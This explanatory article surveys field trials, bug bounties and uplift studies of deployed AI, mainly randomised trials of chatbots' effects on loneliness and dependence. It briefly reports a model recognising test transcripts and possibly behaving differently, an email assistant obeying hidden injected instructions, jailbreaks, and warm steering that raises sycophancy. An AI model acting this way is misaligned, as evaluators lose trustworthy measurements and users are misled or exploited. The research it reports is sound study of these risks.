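# Field tests and bug bounties: how the real-world effects of deployed AI systems are found

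## Why some effects of AI systems appear only in use

A field test of an AI system studies its effects while people use it in real or realistic conditions. A bug bounty is a standing offer, with published rules, to pay outsiders who report flaws in a system. Developers, researchers and governments use both, along with several related methods, to find problems that do not show up in tests before release. They have used the widest range of these methods to study how chatbots affect mental health.

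Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs it on a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports such scores for emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot that displaces a user's relationships, duties or well-being. In this kind of test, which OpenAI described in October 2025, a second language model checks whether each reply breaks the company's policy on unhealthy attachment. Astra did better than its predecessor on the version for users under 18. The prompts came from some of the most difficult conversations in real use, and OpenAI warns against reading the scores as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary conversations.

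A good score on this test means that the replies were acceptable. Emotional reliance develops in a particular person over weeks, and much of it happens away from the chat, as when someone stops returning friends' calls, sleeps badly or neglects work. The same warm reply might comfort one user for an evening and help another withdraw from everyone else.

### Outputs and effects

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term results of people using it (second-order effects) and changes in society at large (third-order effects). Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules, measure first-order effects. Most benchmarks for generative AI score one answer to one question, so they don't measure how people interpret an answer, act on it or change their habits because of it. The paper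 therefore calls for field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks, with random assignment, surveys and logs, under the rules that protect human research subjects.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. Such work is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and even feedback from thousands of people is not enough by itself to support a finding about democracy or the economy. The proposal also comes from a position paper, which reports no experiment.

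In a pilot, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tested chat applications with pre-set prompts, with testers who tried to break the applications' rules, and with people who used them as they might at home. Each method produced a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the pre-set prompts and 2.36 with ordinary users, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 2.80. The gaps remain when one compares only the ratings by NIST's annotators (0.72 against 3.06, and 6.30 against 3.56), so users' own opinions, which entered only the scores from sessions with people, don't fully explain them. The pre-set lists held just five and eight prompts, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they do show that a fixed-prompt score can be too low or too high.

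### What tests before release leave out

One reason is that users differ from testers. Developers often have a language model play the user, because recruiting people takes time. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. On an index of resemblance to people, with a maximum of 100, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. The agent also had a higher success rate with simulated customers than with people. The participants were paid to act out a customer's instructions, so real customers may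 differ even more from the simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the error also varies between groups of users, with simulated users being the poorest stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English.

Test prompts also differ from real messages, often so plainly that a model can recognise a test, and it may then behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model transcripts of its own work and asked which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the test transcripts and mislabelled about 5% of real conversations as tests.

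Williams and colleagues propose to test on real conversations instead. They take a stored conversation from which the company has removed identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counts the bad replies, and the count serves as a forecast for real use. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in real use, the forecast got the direction of change right 92% of the time. Forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The method is still rough. For one model it had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change, and it forecast 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2.

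The simulation also stops after a single reply, so it can miss effects that build up over time. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations and saw no real improvement in their forecasts. This suggests that stopping early does little harm to estimates of how many replies will be bad, but the simulation has no person whose mood or habits could change. In real use, the person and the chatbot influence each other. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a month probably sends it different messages from a newcomer, and gets different replies.

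Other failures are so rare that they appear only when a great many people use the system. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a failure independently has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test with a million has just under a 10% chance of catching it, while a billion conversations would contain about a hundred such failures.

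Jones and colleagues found a partial way round this. They sample many replies to each test prompt and measure the share that show the unwanted behaviour, since a prompt that fails to produce it once may still have a small chance of doing so. They convert each share p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they can fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The calculation assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones.

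People keep changing that mix by putting systems to uses nobody planned, and developers cannot write test prompts for uses they haven't thought of. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who propose a shared system for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, write that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly in settings they had not considered. Schwartz and colleagues call unplanned uses "off-label", a term from medicine, and write that members of the public may discover ones that expert testers would not think to look for.

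### The methods and the questions they answer

NIST describes field testing as a way to learn "whether, how often, and for whom" using a system does good or harm. No single method answers all three questions.

A randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to use a system or not, can establish whether the system causes a change in them. An uplift study is a trial that measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, including harmful tasks such as planning an attack. In a staged release, developers give a system to successively larger groups of users and decide at each step whether to expand, hold or withdraw it. They often combine this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the new version or the old one. Where a system takes over work that people already do, as in clinics and on roads, its operators can measure whether results improve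 as its use spreads.

Usage data, the records of what users and the system said and did, show how often something happens. The usual measure is prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages in which it occurs over a stated period. Surveys, public posts and case reports give more detail about the people affected and what else was going on in their lives. Bug bounties and contests test whether someone can make a failure happen on purpose, typically with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Other reporting channels collect reports of harms that involve no attacker, and help establish what has already gone wrong.

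### Reading the evidence

A made-up trial shows the statistical ideas that recur in this field. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 adults and toss a coin for each to decide who gets a chatbot for a month. The coin toss is the random assignment, and the people who go without the chatbot are the comparison group. At the end of the month, 60 of the 500 people in the chatbot group (12%) report severe loneliness, compared with 45 of the 500 in the comparison group (9%).

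The difference is three percentage points, but chance alone produces some difference between any two groups. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about −0.8 to 6.8 points. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. Because this interval includes zero, the researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot affected loneliness. With ten times as many people and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 1.8 and 4.2 points, and they could conclude that the chatbot made people lonelier.

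A survey could not support that conclusion. Suppose it found that heavy users of chatbots are lonelier than other people. That correlation would have at least three possible explanations: the chatbot may make people lonely, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as a bereavement, may lead to both. Random assignment guards against the last two because it spreads people who were already lonely or bereaved roughly equally between the groups.

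Trials can miss rare harms, though. If none of the 500 people with the chatbot suffers some serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. In a service with 100 million users, that would be 600,000 people.

Longpre and colleagues use *flaw* as the broadest term, for any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy. An *incident* is a real event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred. A set of conditions that may lead to an incident is called a *hazard* by safety engineers and a *vulnerability* by security specialists. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email and obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages has a flaw, which a security specialist would call a vulnerability because an attacker could exploit it. If the assistant sometimes misreads the dose on a prescription,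 with no attacker involved, a safety engineer would call that a hazard. An incident has occurred when someone's address book leaks or someone takes the wrong dose.

### The Singapore Consensus and the comparison with drug trials

The pairing of field tests with bug bounties comes from *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities. The list was drawn up around a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Its discussion of how to assess AI's "downstream" impact has one paragraph on field tests, which covers studies with human participants, uplift studies and bug bounties.

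Bounties get a single sentence there, which gives no reason for the grouping. *Reality Check* offers one. It calls for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, to identify failures, and for field tests to determine how far those failures occur in regular use. A bounty opens red teaming to the public.

The Consensus compares field tests to clinical drug trials, which start small and controlled and then widen, revealing new risks and side effects along the way. A new drug typically goes first to a few dozen people, then to some hundreds, then to thousands in a comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment, and doctors go on reporting side effects after approval. The comparison fits the problem of rare events well. It fits less well in that a drug stays the same molecule throughout, whereas OpenAI adjusts its models' standing instructions after release. Williams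 and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. An early test result may therefore describe a system that has since changed.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a second edition in July, after a meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. They kept the paragraph on field tests almost word for word, including its mention of drug trials. They added beta tests, in which a developer lets some users try a system before its full release, to the discussion of bounties. They also added new examples of measured harm, including an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. They describe the study of AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized in current research".

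The coverage of mental health changed most between the editions. The 2025 edition only listed it among topics that field tests might cover. The 2026 edition cites suicides in which chatbots had played a part, and OpenAI's failure to catch excessive sycophancy (a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest) in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Its priorities for mental health now include real-world trials "with cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials", and monitoring during use to identify people who may be vulnerable. It does not specify how many people the first trial group should include, how long that trial should run, or what result should stop the rollout.

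## Controlled trials of chatbots and mental health

In most randomised trials of chatbots and mental health, researchers recruit volunteers, survey them, have some talk to a chatbot every day for two to six weeks, and then survey everyone again.

Researchers usually measure loneliness, most of them with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Participants answer 3, 8 or 20 questions, depending on the version, about how often they feel, for example, that they lack companionship. Someone with many friends can still feel lonely, so researchers in several trials also ask how often participants see other people. To compare results from different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 SD is a small effect.

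### Voice, text and time spent with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of these trials, and OpenAI published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations alongside it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a livelier "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. The nine groups exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model GPT-4o.

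At the end of the month, people who had used a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than people who had typed, by 0.04 points with the neutral voice and 0.03 with the engaging one. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and participants' scores had an SD of 0.77, so the larger difference is about a twentieth of an SD. If the neutral voice had no effect on loneliness, a difference of at least 0.04 points would occur by chance in about one in 200 trials (p = 0.005; 95% confidence interval roughly −0.07 to −0.01). On a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5, neutral-voice users scored 0.07 points lower than text users, and engaging-voice users scored 0.11 points lower. People assigned to personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

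Random assignment doesn't fully protect these comparisons from bias. Voice users spent longer with the chatbot (5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, against 4.4 with text), and Fang and colleagues adjusted for that. But participants decided how long to talk after they knew their group. People who type for six minutes a day may differ from people who speak for six minutes, and the adjustment treats them as alike.

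Drop-out is a bigger problem. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) were in the final sample. The researchers left out anyone who skipped the task for three days in a row, wrote very little or returned surveys late. If the chatbot made some people miserable and they quit, the results would not show it.

In the most widely reported finding, participants ended up 0.03 points lonelier, scored 0.05 points lower on contact with other people, and scored 0.10 points higher on emotional dependence for each additional standard deviation of daily time with the chatbot. The researchers set only a minimum time, so this is a correlation. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that cannot remove the effect of later events, such as a break-up halfway through the month.

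Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether it would have fallen anyway. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as possible causes.

The researchers also used a language model to classify the chatbot's replies. It labelled 47% of the text replies as empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral-voice replies, and text replies more often reminded users of the value of human company. Yet the text users were slightly lonelier and more dependent at the end. They had also told the chatbot more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking. A developer who had scored only the replies would probably have picked text as the healthiest version.

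### Comparisons with other activities

To learn whether a chatbot changes people, researchers need a comparison group and must choose what its members do instead of chatting. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished (85%) were split almost evenly between the groups. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness, in an 18-question measure of social health, or in how people thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

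A trial with 78 people per group could easily miss a moderate effect. With n people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) SD. For n = 78, that is 0.45 SD, more than twice the 0.2 SD conventionally called small.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who attributed more human qualities to Replika, such as feelings or consciousness, were more likely to say that it had affected their relationships, usually for the better. This is a correlation between two sets of opinions, and the same people's social health scores showed no such pattern. The follow-up four weeks later gives some reassurance that most users did not form a habit. Only 22% of the chatbot users who answered it had kept using Replika after the trial, while 62% of the game players had kept playing.

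In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's press release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of around nine percent. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Li told the podcast Crisis Now that the team had expected the chatbot to do about as well as the human partner.

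The comparison may have favoured the humans. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, writes that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce a participant to other people.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had earlier reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness in the moment about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred during a week of daily use but did not build up. Their result is compatible with Li's if a conversation makes people feel better for a while but has little effect on their loneliness two weeks later.

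### Comparisons with ordinary life

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report the largest of these trials in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the comparison group carried on as usual. The sample had 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). By the end, the people assigned to talk to an AI were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the comparison group, and they ate dinner alone more often. They still rated the conversations as pleasant.

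The three economists had set out their analysis in advance, in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). They planned to estimate the effect from this equation:

Y₂ = α + βT + γY₁ + θX + ε

Y₁ and Y₂ are a person's scores at the start and end. T is 1 for people told to talk to an AI and 0 for the others, X stands for characteristics such as age and household size, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The main result is β, the average effect of the instruction. Everyone is analyzed in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the instruction, which avoids the MIT trial's problem with comparing heavy and light users. If many people ignored the instruction, β understates the effect of the conversations.

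The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish the trial, enough to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction, scored from 0 to 10, had a standard deviation of two points, that difference would be about an eighth of a point. The harm could therefore be statistically significant without being large.

The plan also describes how the conversations might help people express their worries and cope with them, or might encourage people to dwell on their problems. Co-author Louis Fréget leaned towards the second explanation when Osmonbekov asked about the results. If that is right, the cause may be a month of daily attention to personal troubles, with or without an AI. A third group that wrote about its feelings every day would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of that attention. Participants also knew which group they were in and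 reported their own moods, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in a six-week trial at several institutions, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to De Freitas, a co-author, college students who received a wellness-oriented AI companion ended the trial with better emotional and general well-being, less loneliness and a stronger feeling of connection to their university than students who did not receive one.

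Chandra and colleagues ran a smaller five-week trial, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise. They asked 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The chatbot users grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they increasingly said they liked spending time with other people.

### Changing the dose

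Chatbots range from curt assistants to simulated romantic partners, so some researchers have randomised the chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's warmth as a drug trial varies the dose. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues looked for a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, that would make the model seek a relationship with the user when they added it to the activations at one layer. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and changed its activations at layer 31 as follows:

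h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had personal experiences and expresses interest in the user as a person. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal.

To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of conversations, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. A training algorithm then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse.

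The trial steered the model rather than simply instructing it to be friendly, because a user can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked for a change of manner mid-conversation, models following a written instruction moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points. Participants in the trial therefore could not easily change the level of relationship-seeking they were assigned.

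The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used only values of λ between −1 and 1, but some of the effects it found may still be due to flattery.

The researchers began the trial with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They assigned each person to one of five doses, to conversations about either emotional topics or UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) finished, and drop-out did not differ between the groups. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session, and 87% returned about a month later.

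### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues tested an idea from research on addiction. Psychologists distinguish between *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, and *wanting* it, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but in addiction they can diverge, so a gambler may feel a stronger urge to go to the casino while enjoying it less.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others more. Across the month, the relationship-seeking versions had an average advantage of 7.4 points (95% interval 5.4 to 9.5), but they were no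 more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, −1.9 to 2.3).

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. This measure, which the researchers call *separation distress*, was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster with warmer chatbots. At the end, people who had used a warm version also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher (3.2 to 8.5). A single session had no such effect a month later.

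"Separation distress" is a strong term for agreeing with one mild statement. Most of the rise came in the last week, when all the participants were about to lose a paid daily activity. Neither point explains the difference between the warm and cold versions, since the researchers asked both groups the same question and paid them the same way.

To check what people said about their feelings, Kirk and colleagues let them spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high in the month-long trial as in the single-session trial. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and within the month-long trial the warm versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

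The effects did not simply grow with the dose. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of this form to their main measures:

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For engagement and attachment, b₁ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative, so the curve rises from the cold end, peaks at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and then falls. People found the warmest version somewhat off-putting. The researchers also used a language model to score 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores rose over time, and the typical 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28, not far below the peak.

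Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train the chatbot to produce more of the preferred kind. If those judgements came from a first conversation, they would favour a warm chatbot by 11 points, but most of that gap disappears within a month.

The month of conversations brought no measurable improvement in mental health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Between users of the warm and cold versions, emotional health differed by 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). Participants who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). People did feel better immediately after talking to a warm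 chatbot, and the improvement was 2.5 points out of 100 larger than after talking to a cold one.

Added warmth did no detectable good in the month-long trial, which used random assignment. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it cannot show whether a month with any chatbot is better or worse than a month without one. The researchers also compared the month-long group with the single-session group and found that people who had discussed emotional topics daily were no better or worse off (0.01 SD, −0.04 to 0.07). That comparison is only suggestive, for the same reason as with the goodbyes.

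### Why the results differ

The trials disagree about whether chatbots make people more or less lonely, but they also compared different things.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 enrolled, 981 in final sample | 4 weeks | Voice against text | Slightly lower with voice |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 signed up, 1,820 finished | 4 weeks | Warm against cold chatbot | No clear difference in social health, which includes loneliness |
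| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 assigned, 155 finished | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Li | 296 | 2 weeks | Journal or fellow student | Same as journal, higher than with fellow student |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |
| Cachia and colleagues | College students | 6 weeks | No app | Lower |

Results also depend on when researchers survey participants. People often feel better just after a conversation, but little of this improvement mostly remains when they are surveyed after several weeks. Kirk and colleagues saw both the initial improvement and its fading in the same participants.

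The results of Fréget and Cachia are the hardest to reconcile, because both compared a chatbot with doing nothing special and found opposite effects. The difference between the products may explain this. Cachia's students received an app intended to improve well-being, while the French study let participants, whose only instruction was to talk about personal matters, use any general chatbot they liked. A wellness app might steer a worried student towards sleep, exercise or friends, while a general chatbot might keep discussing the worry for as long as the user wished. The participants also differed. Many students have just left home and have plenty of potential friends nearby, so a small push may be enough to get them to meet someone.

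The trials also tested different models. Fang's participants used GPT-4o, and Kirk's used an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones of the time. The French trial was due to run in January and February 2026, according to its registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, so its participants could choose newer systems. Models also differ in manner, and Kirk's results suggest that this affects attachment.

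The trials also differ from everyday life because the researchers told people to talk to the chatbots. Someone who opens a companion app because they have nobody to call may get more out of it than a volunteer told to talk for ten minutes, and may also be more likely to become dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up is consistent with this, since most of their participants stopped using Replika once they were no longer paid to. Assigning use lets researchers measure its effect, but mostly on people who would not have chosen to use a chatbot.

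None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks. Surveys of people who already use companion apps can cover much longer periods, but they lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, covered about a year.

### Average effects and severe harm

A chatbot's average effect can be near zero even if it severely harms a few people. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on 99% of users and worsens the emotional health of the other 1% by 2 SD, enough to move an average person below about 98% of the population. The average effect would be a decline of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 SD, well inside Kirk's interval for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05). But among 100 million users, a million would be severely harmed.

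Benefits to some users can also hide harm to others in the average. If 20% of users improve by 0.2 SD, 10% get worse by 0.4 SD, and the rest don't change, the average change is zero.

Kirk and colleagues tracked each participant's liking and wanting over the month, and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. From such figures they calculated the *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected. It is 1 ÷ (p₁ − p₀), where p₁ is the share affected among the exposed and p₀ the share among the rest. It was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference of about four percentage points. It was 11 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, compared with people who had neither emotional topics nor a warm chatbot. However, wanting more and liking less were both measured by questionnaire, and a participant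 could show this pattern without any trouble in daily life.

Researchers can also check whether people who were already struggling did worse. Guingrich and Graziano sorted their chatbot users by loneliness, self-esteem and mental health, and the 31 more vulnerable ones reported no greater effect on their relationships than the other 47. But a group of 31 could easily include nobody who would have come to serious harm.

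Detecting an effect on serious crises requires much larger trials. If a chatbot doubled the monthly rate of psychiatric crises from one person in 1,000 to two, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is nearly four times as many as in the French trial. They would also have to keep in touch with people in crisis, who may be the most likely to stop answering surveys.

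Participants in these trials also used the chatbots only briefly. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and saw none, and their heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. De Freitas describes interviews with 14 Replika users whose daily sessions lasted from minutes to hours. If the danger lies in long sessions, a trial in which people typically chat for five or ten minutes provides little evidence about it.

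### Trials with vulnerable people

Researchers can study people at risk by recruiting them for a trial. PsyPost describes a trial with 120 severely lonely college students, some of whom followed a detailed plan for using Replika. They regularly told it how they felt, had long personal conversations with it and took psychological assessments. The researchers concluded that Replika can alleviate loneliness, although such a plan resembles a course of treatment more than everyday use.

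The objection to such trials is that researchers would be giving vulnerable people something they suspect is harmful. Medical ethics generally requires real uncertainty, called equipoise, about which group in a trial will do better. The French result makes it harder to claim that uncertainty for a trial that asks lonely people to discuss their problems with a general chatbot every day. Payment is another concern, because people who need the money may stay in a trial that is making them feel worse.

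On the other hand, a third of the adults who signed up for Kirk's trial had already used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Companies can make a chatbot warmer for everyone at once, without a comparison group or a plan to measure the effects on users. If researchers leave vulnerable people out of trials, those people will still use chatbots, and anyone trying to protect them will have only correlations and individual cases as evidence.

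Researchers have used safeguards to reduce the risk. An ethics board approved the MIT and OpenAI trial, and the researchers told participants where to find mental health support at the start and after every survey. Kirk and colleagues sent weekly debriefs and, at the end, explained the purpose of the trial and gave advice on relationships with AI. They also put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used the button only for technical problems. This is limited evidence of safety, since someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may not see the dependence as harm.

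Safeguards can conflict with one another and with the aims of a trial. Fréget and colleagues protected participants' privacy by never seeing their conversations, so they could not have spotted a user who was talking about suicide. Regular debriefs may make people more careful than they would be at home, so a trial that uses them may underestimate the harm in ordinary use.

Researchers could avoid adding exposure by recruiting people who already talk to chatbots for hours and randomly assigning some of them to a colder version or to shorter sessions. Kirk's participants came to like the cold versions more over time. But reducing use has its own risks. De Freitas reports grief among Replika users after the company removed an erotic role-play feature. Such a trial would therefore need to make the change gradually and watch for distress in the people who were cutting down.

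## Tests with recruited participants on tasks and everyday use

Researchers also recruit people to measure effects besides changes in mood, such as whether an AI system helps them finish a job sooner or gives them a travel plan they could follow.

### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, the uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ ÷ p₀, where p₁ is the share of the group with AI that succeeds at the task and p₀ is the share of the group without AI that does. When nearly everyone in both groups finishes the task, researchers compare how long it took.

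Governments and AI companies use studies with recruited participants to judge whether a model would help someone cause serious harm. A benchmark can show that a model answers difficult questions about biology, but a beginner also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use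 the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) switched off. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues therefore found no significant difference, but their data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

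The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

By other measures, AI may have helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and came closest to a significant advantage in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 (no effect).

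Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because handling laboratory equipment is easier to show than to describe in text.

Besides having poor manual skill, participants often received incorrect advice from the models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues found this in the participants' transcripts and reported it in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Models from 2026 were more accurate, which would help novices who had been following wrong instructions. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

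### Software developers

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has run uplift studies on ordinary work. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), covered 246 tasks that 16 developers chose from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task, so they could compare the same people working with and without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

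In August 2025, METR began a second trial of newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

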